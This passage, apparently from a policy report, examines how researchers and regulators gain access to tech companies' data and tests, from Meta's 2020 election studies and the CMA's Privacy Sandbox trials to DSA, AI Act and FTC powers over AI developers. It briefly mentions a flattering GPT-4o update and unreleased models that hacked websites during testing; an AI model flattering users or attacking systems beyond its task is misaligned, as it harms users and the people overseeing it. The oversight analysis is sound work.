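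A second experiment on Facebook had a similar result. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how much users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among the 23,377 participants, such content made up 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. They warned that the experiment could not capture the effects of the years people had already spent on Facebook.

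This experiment was much more ethical than Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion experiment. Nyhan and colleagues recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds, obtained informed consent and let them withdraw. They also had a rule for stopping the experiment early if it affected people's welfare much more than expected. An AI developer could adopt all of these practices for a commissioned test of a chatbot, although the volunteers might differ from other users, as they did in this experiment.

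### Who had the final say

The academics had strong terms on paper. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the text of the papers. They registered their plans publicly before the data were available, so they could not change the question unnoticed after seeing the results. Meta could not block a paper because of its results. It paid for the research, but the academics took none of its money. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

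The project had an official observer to check this. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and spent more than 500 hours observing in all. He concluded in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but was "independence by permission". He did not think others should copy the arrangement, and explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

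One reason was that the academics never held the raw data. University researchers normally have the data on their own computers, where they can look for things nobody has thought of. These academics refused to become temporary Meta employees, so they checked code and watched Meta's staff run it on a shared screen. They took no money from Meta but had to trust its staff to handle the data.

Meta also limited what the academics could study. It could refuse a proposal that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation, which seems fair. But it also rejected suggestions that the academics design new versions of the feed and test whether these would reduce polarisation, so they could only switch off or adjust what Facebook already had.

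Former Meta employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Wagner saw one case that fit this description. One team of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. The academics had no way to tell either, and an evaluator who works from a developer's answers would be in the same position.

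Meta's staff also guided the order of the papers. They recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. There were innocent reasons for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and prestigious journals like them. But the first four papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the papers added to the evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both thought that Clegg's statement went beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected. The later papers have appeared slowly. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six in total by December 2024,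 four years after the election.

Andrew Guess, who was involved in the studies, disagreed with Wagner. He told Princeton SPIA that they were a successful model of how insiders and outsiders could produce credible evidence while protecting privacy. He has a point, since Wagner himself thought the academics probably couldn't have run the experiments any other way. The rules on authorship also seem to have worked. The weakness, which soon mattered a great deal, was that although the academics controlled the analysis, Meta still controlled the platform they were studying.

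### The feed changed during the study

The chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's standard ranking as its control. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this ranking differed from usual for much of the time. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

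Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using the link dataset that Facebook had built for Social Science One. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that this kind of content was 40.9% less common in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Some of that difference may have come from the temporary measures rather than Facebook's usual algorithm.

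A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have mattered. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, its share in the normal feed was 59.1, a gap of 41%. If the measures had lowered the normal feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1/0.76), and the gap would have been 22%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day. If the 24% fall applied only to those days, the average reduction was about 13%, and the gap without the measures would have been about 32%. On these assumptions, the measures could explain between a quarter and a half of the reported gap, but the normal algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

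These figures are uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues used a different definition of untrustworthy content from the one in the experiment, and noted that a surge of false stories about the election may have hidden some of the measures' effect. The calculation also assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feeds, which might be wrong if people had less misinformation to pass on.

Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, acknowledging in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. That caveat about other possible algorithms is reasonable, but it does not tell readers that the algorithm changed halfway through. *Science* published the criticism in 2024 with an editorial that said the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts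 on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The findings on attitudes may also be affected, to an unknown extent. Nyhan and colleagues measured all their survey outcomes after the election, when the measures could have been in force. If Meta had already calmed everyone's feed, changing some people's feeds further might have had less effect than usual. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique addressed to two of the project's academics, argues that Meta's silence about the measures casts doubt on the data in general. It also objects to relying on the company's own classifiers, which labeled content as political or uncivil. Nyhan and colleagues disclosed using Facebook's classifiers, but outsiders can't replicate a result without the tool that produced it.

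There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the research. It was trying to prevent unrest, and may have succeeded. But as Bagchi and colleagues note, a company that knows when researchers are studying it could alter its algorithm to improve its image. Meta did not have to register changes to its feed in advance, as the academics did with their research plans. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effects they had.

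For the same reason, an outside study of an AI system would need a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its safeguards. With such a list from Meta, Guess and colleagues could have compared the groups before and after each change, and so measured the effects of the emergency measures that were a flaw in their experiment. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a wider tension in the project between precise statistical estimates and knowledge that applies elsewhere. A precise estimate of what one feed did in one autumn may be out of date by the time it is published.

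### Doing without the company

Researchers have since run experiments on feeds without the company's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter, in real time. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and their software changed how prominently those posts appeared. The researchers found that after ten days, this had changed how participants felt about their political opponents.

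Another team studied the effect of switching X's algorithm on. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, in which the algorithmic "For You" feed shifted people's opinions towards conservative positions. The effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the team had wondered whether Meta's experiment found no effect because it only switched the algorithm off. If an algorithm has a lasting effect, switching it off for people who had used it for years would not undo the change, and the experiment would show no effect.

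X in the 2020s is a different platform from Facebook in 2020, so these results don't prove that the Meta experiments were wrong. They do suggest that seeing no change after switching a feature off is weak evidence that switching it on was harmless. Similarly, if a company took a flattering chatbot model away from long-term users and found no improvement in a month, it could not conclude that the model had done them no harm.

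Independent experiments are usually too small to study rare harms. Outsiders can rearrange what a website sends to someone's screen, but they can't give that person an earlier checkpoint of the model or find out which version of an A/B test the person was in.

### Access that Meta could withdraw

Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may also lose the access they have. The clearest case is CrowdTangle, a Meta-owned tool that journalists and academics used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. King and Persily had helped researchers get access to it, and Facebook said in 2020 that those using the link dataset would keep that access. Allen and colleagues used CrowdTangle's counts of public shares to check how the 100-share rule distorted the link data.

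Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more kinds of content in some respects, but researchers have to apply for access and most news organisations don't qualify. People who had used CrowdTangle to expose misinformation could do nothing about the closure because no law had required Meta to provide the tool.

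Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the link dataset since 2022, so nobody could repeat their analysis for a later election. They also noted that X and Reddit had become less open. In 2021, Facebook banned the accounts of a New York University team that was studying misinformation on its platform and had tried to collect data without permission.

A company under pressure has good reasons to stop sharing data, even if it is acting in good faith. Sharing costs money, creates legal risk and mostly produces bad publicity. An AI developer that promises access faces the same pressures, however sincere the promise.

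### A legal right to ask

The EU tried to solve this problem with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the serious risks their services pose to society, and to undergo yearly audits at their own expense. Article 40 lets outside researchers examine the same risks.

A researcher must go through several steps to get non-public data. For example, a university team might want to know whether a video app's recommendations harm teenagers' mental health.

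1. The team writes an application. It must show that it belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests, say who funds the work, and explain why it needs the data and how it will protect them. It must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. It applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the company has its EU base. For many of the largest companies this is Ireland. The team can apply through its own country's coordinator instead, which gives a first opinion, but the coordinator in the company's country still decides.
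3. If the application meets the conditions, the coordinator grants the team the status of vetted researcher and sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
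5. The company provides the data, if necessary in a secure environment, and the team analyses them and publishes.

The biggest change from the Meta project is in who can refuse a research question. Meta could turn one down because it didn't want to test new kinds of feed. Under Article 40, the company can object only on grounds written in the law, and a public authority rules on the objection. The team's choice of questions is still limited, because its research must help people understand the risks named in the Act or judge whether the company is dealing with them properly.

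The detailed rules are in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, that the European Commission adopted in July 2025 and that came into force that October. Its introductory text gives examples of data that researchers can request, including the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations and the results of pre-launch A/B tests on new features. Another example is networks of relationships between users, the kind of data that Meta refused to give one of its academic teams. Researchers aren't guaranteed any of this data, since each request must still be necessary and proportionate. But a company would find it hard to argue that A/B results are outside the law altogether.

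The delegated act also addresses the problem of staff who answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Companies must publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers have some idea of what to ask for, though each company writes its own overview. Article 40 gives researchers only data that already exist, so they can't use it to make a company repeat a test with a better measure of harm. The Commission's own investigative powers go further.

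Vetted access is still new. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that one early user, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, is using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results take readers away from news sites. An AI auditor would choose similar subjects, and Google would have had little reason to invite this research.

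Enforcement has so far concentrated on access to public data, which is easier to provide. A separate provision, Article 40(12), entitles researchers at nonprofits as well as universities to data that anyone can already see on a platform. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too difficult to obtain, with burdensome procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. X had put up unnecessary barriers to public data and forbidden eligible researchers to collect it themselves. The other two breaches concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

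The fine shows that regulators can enforce the right, but it came more than two years after X's duties under the Act began and concerned posts that anyone could read in a browser. Companies have much stronger reasons to resist requests for experiments and internal records.

### What researchers could ask of OpenAI

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now extends to an AI developer, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use the Act to demand its non-public data.

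The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. The clearest requests would therefore concern search, such as how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, or whether a change to the ranking sent users to less reliable medical advice. If OpenAI had tested that change on some of its users first, a vetted team could ask for the A/B test results.

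It is less clear whether researchers could ask about ordinary conversations. The Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. They add that even if it isn't, a model's training and design affect the quality of its search answers. Because OpenAI must assess risks to users' mental well-being, on their reading a team could have asked for the tests of the flattering GPT-4o update and a sample of conversations from each group. OpenAI could reply that the test concerned the chatbot's personality, not search. The question will remain unsettled until a coordinator has to decide it.

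OpenAI could also object that its reward signals and safety classifiers are trade secrets, since protecting trade secrets is one of the permitted grounds for asking a coordinator to change a request. This objection would be stronger than it is for most of a social network's data, because a competitor could use the signals and classifiers to build a better model. A secure room would address much of the objection if the team could leave with its results but not the system's design.

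The right to public data under Article 40(12) will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network. Public posts are a large part of what researchers want to study on X or Facebook. Most of what happens in ChatGPT is private, so the right would cover little more than what the interface shows to everyone. OpenAI is also bringing advertising to ChatGPT in Europe and must publish an archive of the ads, which will give researchers some help.

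Even on a generous reading, the Act doesn't cover much of what a safety auditor needs. It regulates services that companies offer to the public in the EU, and it was written to address harms such as illegal content and election interference. Auditors presumably couldn't use it to get the logs of an agent that only OpenAI's own staff use, or the checkpoints of a model still in training.

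## Regulators' powers to see and order a company's tests

A vetted researcher in the EU can ask only for data that a company already holds. Depending on the law, regulators may have broader powers to obtain the results of tests a company has run, inspect a system while it is working, or order a new test. A regulator looking into OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, for example, might have wanted to see the A/B results, inspect the software that counted users' ratings, and have the test repeated with a measure of sycophancy added, but few regulators could have demanded all three.

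| Regime | Obtain existing results | Inspect a working system | Order a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments (UK, 2022–2025) | Yes | Yes, mainly through a trustee and a technical expert | Nearly: the regulator could propose its own design and reopen its case if Google refused |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK competition law) | Yes | Through an appointed expert, or directly if the company disobeys | Yes, including on live users |
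| Online Safety Act (UK law on harmful content) | Yes | Yes, remotely | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (EU platform laws) | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Meta's housing advertisement settlement (US, 2022) | Yes | Through an outside reviewer | Regular measurements on an agreed metric |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes | Yes, the model | The regulator can test the model itself |
| Federal Trade Commission demands (US, 2026) | Yes | No | No |
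| California and New York AI laws | Summaries and incident reports | No | No |
| Voluntary government testing | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |

### Google's promise to the competition regulator

The most detailed example of a regulator shaping a company's experiments comes from online advertising. Advertising firms recognise people across websites using third-party cookies, which are small pieces of data that a company other than the website's owner stores in a visitor's browser. Google planned to replace these cookies in its Chrome browser with a set of more private tools called the Privacy Sandbox. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that rival advertising firms would lose their data while Google kept its own.

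In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. The CMA (2025) explained that other firms had distrusted Google's assurances, partly because Google knew much more than they did about how well the tools worked. Outsiders are in much the same position with an AI developer's safety claims.

The CMA's *Appendix 1B Comparison of final commitments* (2022) sets out the commitments in full. They required Google to seek the CMA's agreement on the design of any significant test of the new tools. Google also had to share the results and, on request and where practicable, the relevant analyses stored in its own systems. If the two sides disagreed about a test, the CMA could propose its own design. If Google did not accept that design within 20 working days, the CMA could resume its investigation or impose temporary measures. Google could run other tests in its own way, but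 it had to tell the CMA in advance, which made it harder to run several tests and report only the best result.

The CMA therefore couldn't simply order a test, but Google had good reasons not to refuse one. Google also had to wait at least 60 days after announcing that it would remove the cookies before it could do so. The CMA could extend this wait to 120 days, and a bad test result could still have stopped the launch.

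### How Chrome sorted its users

To judge the new tools, the CMA wanted to compare them both with keeping the cookies and with removing them without a replacement. Its *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2023) proposed two ways of doing this. Advertising firms could ignore the cookies in some of their auctions for advertising space, or Chrome could block the cookies altogether in some browsers.

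According to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), Google had Chrome randomly assign browsers to four groups and label each browser so that advertising firms could tell which group it was in.

| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 1% | In use | Available, but testers ignored them |
| Label-only treatment | 7.5% | Available, but testers ignored them | In use |
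| Cookie-blocked treatment | 0.75% | Blocked | In use |
| Control 2 | 0.25% | Blocked | Blocked |

The CMA gave more weight to tests that blocked the cookies. In the label-only group, a firm that ignored the cookies could be bidding against firms outside the experiment that still used them. It would lose auctions to those firms, and removing the cookies would look more harmful than it was. But Google blocked cookies for only 1% of traffic, because doing so could break websites.

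The label-only group was ten times the size of the cookie-blocked treatment group, but if outcomes vary equally in each group, its comparison with Control 1 had a margin of error only about 30% smaller. The margin of error is proportional to √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two groups' shares of traffic. This gives √(1/1 + 1/7.5), or about 1.06, for the label-only group and √(1/1 + 1/0.75), or about 1.53, for the cookie-blocked treatment. The small control group limits the precision of both comparisons, so a regulator negotiating over a test should pay as much attention to the size of the control group as to the number of people who get the new version.

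The CMA acknowledged that the labels let firms see which group each browser was in, so firms might treat the groups differently for reasons unrelated to the tools. It accepted this risk because firms needed to know where to use the new tools. A developer that runs an A/B test for a regulator will also know which users are in it, and could take extra care with them.

The CMA suggested outcomes to measure, such as publishers' revenue per advertisement shown and page loading speed, but let firms add their own. It asked them to report their margins of error and describe the make-up of their groups, so that it could check whether the random assignment had worked. Google funded some firms' testing on condition that they sent their results to the CMA.

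During the trial, a bug caused another Chrome privacy feature to delete data that the new tools had stored. The CMA (2024) disclosed this in a quarterly report, along with Google's estimate that the bug affected less than 1% of users in the cookie-blocking experiment. Google switched the feature off for the test traffic until it had a fix. Readers of the results could therefore find out about this small problem, whereas readers of the 2020 Facebook experiment had no such notice of Meta's emergency changes to the feed.

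### The trustee and the technical expert

Google also had to pay for a monitoring trustee. The CMA (2022) approved Google's choice, the Dutch bank ING, in March 2022. ING's job was to check that Google did not favour its own advertising business, misuse certain data or try to get around these promises. The consultancy S-RM joined as technical expert. The CMA expected it mainly to analyse how data moved through Google's systems and whether the controls on access to that data were secure.

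Both could look at much more than a regulator normally sees. In early 2024 the trustee examined Google's internal logs and records to check whether staff were following the company's stated procedures. It studied the controls meant to keep people's Chrome browsing history out of Google's advertising systems, and questioned major design decisions while Google was still making them. An AI regulator might similarly want someone to check whether staff investigate a monitor's alerts, as the safety report says they do.

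The trustee reported no breaches in that period, and the CMA (2024) reported none in the following months. Several advertising firms alleged that Google had broken its promises. The CMA disagreed, but raised the substance of their complaints with Google. The lack of reported breaches is only modest evidence that the arrangement worked, because the trustee spent much of its time preparing to enforce limits on Google's use of data that never took effect. Those limits would have started only once the cookies had gone.

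The trustee's formal duties did not include the experiments, which the CMA oversaw itself with help from outside firms. By April 2023 the CMA had spoken to more than 40 firms and groups, according to its *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023). This gave it criticism that Google didn't control. Advertising firms knew the market well and stood to lose money if Google's tests were misleading. An AI regulator would find it harder to recruit such informed critics, since a chatbot's users can't see its tests and rival developers may not want stricter rules for themselves.

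### What the trials found

The CMA received reports from Google and 24 other businesses, 23 of which provided test results. Without third-party cookies, publishers earned around 30% less per advertisement shown, even with the new tools. In Google's test, the loss was 27% for publishers using its Ad Manager service and 15% for those using AdSense.

Control 2 allowed the CMA to estimate how much the tools had helped. Without it, the experiment would have measured only the loss. The CMA calculated that the tools had reduced the loss by 13 percentage points on Ad Manager and 3 on AdSense. Without any replacement, the losses would have been about 40% and 18%, so the tools recovered roughly a third of the lost revenue on Ad Manager and a sixth on AdSense.

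Some evidence also supported the CMA's original worry. Google's sites seemed likely to suffer less than the rest of the market, although YouTube did worse than the search engine. Ad Manager showed about 9% more advertisements in the traffic without cookies, as one would expect if business were moving from rivals to Google. But Google had run its test before most rivals were using the tools properly, so the CMA gave this result little weight.

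The CMA's access to Google's data made a clear difference in at least two places. In one, Google's headline results left out traffic that the tools could not yet handle but that Google planned to support. This was defensible as a way to predict how the finished tools would perform, but generous as a description of the tools as they stood. The CMA also examined figures that included this traffic, and several were worse.

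The CMA also noticed that Google had measured sales with the new tools in one group and with its existing technology in the other. Fewer recorded sales in the treatment group could mean either that people bought less or that the new tools missed some purchases. The CMA judged that this test was not enough by itself.

Google had also run an A/A test, which measured the same sales on the same browsers with both technologies, so any disagreement had to come from the measurement. In two of the three Google products tested, the new tool's count of sales after a click was off by more than 20% for over two-thirds of campaigns. Its count of sales to people who had seen an advertisement without clicking on it was off by that much for more than 95% of campaigns. A regulator could use this method on an AI developer's logs, running the old and new safety classifiers on the same conversations before concluding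 that a fall in alerts meant a fall in harm.

Even with this help, the CMA did not treat the results as truly causal. Many publishers had not invested in the new tools, so less advertising space was for sale in the treatment group than there would be after a full launch. Advertisers could also move their budgets to browsers that still had cookies, an option they would lose if cookies disappeared everywhere. Both problems probably exaggerated the harm. Another problem had the opposite effect: some sellers recognised users by other means and passed this information into auctions as if it had come from a cookie, which made the groups more alike.

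Randomly assigning browsers could not remove these biases, because the businesses in the market worked across all the groups. The effects of an AI agent that trades or negotiates with other people would be similarly hard to isolate.

### Why the commitments ended

The results were never used for their intended purpose, because Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies. In July 2024 it announced that it would keep them and ask users whether they wanted them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. The CMA published its analysis of the trials in June 2025.

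All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed the release. Some pointed out that Google could change its mind again or restrict tracking in other ways. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies and that there was no evidence of a new plan. It also relied on the trial results, which suggested that the tools were too weak to affect competition much while cookies remained. On 17 October 2025 it released Google from the commitments, more than two years before they were due to expire. The same day, Google said it would retire most of the tools.

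The regulator helped design a randomised trial on roughly a tenth of Chrome's traffic, and the change it feared did not happen, so it's hard to call the oversight a failure. But other firms had put considerable effort into tests of tools that Google then abandoned, and the oversight ended when Google dropped the plan that had prompted it. AI developers change their plans at least as often, so a regulator would do better to attach its powers to the company, or to a type of risk, than to one planned launch.

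### Test powers written into UK law

Since January 2025, section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to require a company to "perform a specified demonstration or test", whether or not the company agrees. The CMA can also require the company to change its usual conduct towards "some or all users", which appears to cover an A/B test.

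The same section can require a company to collect or keep information it would otherwise not have. That would help an AI auditor if a company had never measured a harm or was about to delete its logs.

The power to watch tests is narrower. Under section 71 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, CMA staff can observe a test or supervise data collection only if the company has already failed to comply with a demand for information or to help an appointed expert. The power applies to companies that the CMA has designated as especially powerful or is investigating for breaking the rules. Staff can't use it to enter premises abroad, but they can access information and services held there.

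Short of that, the CMA can appoint what the law calls a skilled person, or make the company appoint one. Under the CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*, the expert could be an accounting firm or a software engineer, and the company may have to pay. The company must give the expert any help they reasonably need, including access to equipment and staff. The expert's reports will usually stay confidential, but the CMA will publish the number of appointments each year.

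Amazon objected to the power to order tests and changes in conduct, calling it unprecedented. A live test can cost a company money and worsen the service for some of its customers, who won't have agreed to take part in a regulator's experiment. The idea wasn't entirely new, as the Privacy Sandbox trial shows, but Google had agreed to that trial. There is no well-known case so far of the CMA ordering a test against a company's wishes.

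An AI safety regulator couldn't use these powers as they stand. The CMA can use them only for its work on digital markets, which mostly concerns competition. According to the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, it designated Google in October 2025 for general search services, and the notice treats the Gemini assistant as outside general search. The CMA might order a test of whether Google's AI summaries take readers from news sites, but it would struggle to justify one about biological weapons.

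The Online Safety Act 2023 is more directly about safety. It requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful material. Section 100 gives all three powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can demand information from these services, make them generate information they don't have, and require them to let it watch remotely, in real time, as an algorithm operates or as they perform a test that Ofcom has specified. Ofcom has said that the Act covers some AI chatbots, including those that search several websites, but the Act applies to harmful content and not to risks such as an agent escaping its developer's control.

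The best-known use of section 100 shows that even existing documents can be difficult to obtain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests, including one for the site's assessment of its own risks. 4chan's lawyers said the site would not pay.

### Algorithms under the EU's platform laws

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest platforms compete, lets the European Commission demand access to a company's data and algorithms and information about its testing. During an inspection, officials can require the company to explain how these work. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers to oversee the risks that the largest platforms pose to society. Companies must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms on request. Vetted researchers can request data separately under Article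 40 of that law.

In January 2025 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to investigate how X recommends posts. It told X to hand over internal documents on its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about any changes during the rest of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces so its staff could examine directly how posts spread. The preservation order was sensible because X might otherwise have changed the system without keeping a record of the changes.

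Neither law expressly allows the Commission to order a randomised test on users, but the Commission can accept binding commitments from a company under either, so it could negotiate a trial much as the CMA did.

### An agreed number for Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its advertising system discriminated by race and sex when deciding which users would see housing advertisements. They settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the relevant law. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a new delivery system and prove that it worked.

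In January 2023, the two sides agreed on the metric that would serve as proof. Each housing advertisement has an eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's choices and could have seen it, and an actual audience, the users to whom Meta showed it. The metric, called the variance, is the share of the actual audience that would have to change for its make-up to match that of the eligible audience. Suppose half of the eligible users are women, but 58% of the people who saw the advertisement were. Replacing women with men in 8% of the actual audience would remove the difference, so the variance is 8%.

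By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when comparing the sexes, and for 81% when comparing estimated racial and ethnic groups. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures every four months, and a federal court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

The Justice Department had an easier task than the CMA because its agreement with Meta already set the number that counted as a good result, so nobody had to argue about it afterwards. But this definition of success was narrow. If an advertiser's own choices had excluded most Black users from the eligible audience, Meta's system could match that audience perfectly and pass. Meta also had to estimate people's race, partly from their surnames and where they lived, so errors in those estimates would affect the score.

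A similar agreement with an AI developer might limit how much an update could increase flattery or encouragement of delusions in a random sample of conversations. Such a limit would suit common harms that can be defined in advance, but would be of little use against a rare catastrophe or a kind of misbehaviour nobody anticipated when choosing the metric.

### What the EU can ask of an AI developer

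The EU's AI Act comes closest of any law to giving a regulator safety powers over the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep about their models, and any other information it needs to check compliance. This could include stored evaluation scores and the results of past A/B tests, if they are relevant to a duty in the Act. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must assess and reduce that risk, so the Commission should often be able to demand their records of dangerous model behaviour.

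Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either because the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code. The office could therefore run tests that the developer had never tried. But the article concerns the model and does not mention experiments on its users. The office could measure how much a chatbot flatters people, but it has no clear power to make the company randomly assign the chatbot to a million people and measure the effects on them.

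Under the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, signatories promise to have independent experts test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified after a proper search. They also promise some evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code does not give the regulator a new power, since the developer normally chooses the evaluators and arranges their access.

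Developers worry that so much access will expose their secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest precautions used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically. The same precautions would suit the AI Office's experts.

The Act's research exemption may leave a larger gap. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this gives the Commission no power over a developer's internal tests, even when they go badly wrong. The argument matters because, in several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, unreleased models hacked websites during testing.

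The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exclusion does not seem to reach a model attacking real websites, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these attacks. A stronger argument against exempting all unreleased models is that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to any model before its release. Even so, a regulator that wanted the checkpoints of an unreleased model should expect to argue about it in court.

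### Demands for documents in the United States

No US federal law gives a regulator comparable access to AI models, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has turned to consumer protection. Axios reported that on 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit (Curi, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question executives under oath and to send demands to other AI organisations. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

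The FTC also asked for the companies' marketing materials. These are useful to an agency that can act against deception, because it can compare what a company told customers about safety with the results of the company's own tests. If a company advertised a safeguard as reliable when an evaluation had shown that it often failed, the stored scores could become the main evidence against the company.

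Such a demand lets the FTC obtain documents, written answers and testimony, but not operate an unreleased model or order an A/B test. The agency may also find it hard to act on a danger that a company has described honestly, or one that threatens people who aren't the company's customers. A developer that knows its evaluation results may end up in a lawsuit also has a reason to run fewer tests or record the results less frankly. A duty to test, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would make that harder.

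California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The last duty is unusual because it covers models the public may never see. But the company writes these summaries itself, and the law gives the state no right to examine the logs behind them.

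New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires an independent expert to check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that tested Gemini on encrypted questions, has endorsed an Illinois bill that would add such checks.

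### When governments test by invitation

Government institutes already run some of the tests that regulators might want to order. They do so with the developer's permission, so the two sides can start work before a law exists. A company may also be franker with a technical partner than with an agency that could fine it.

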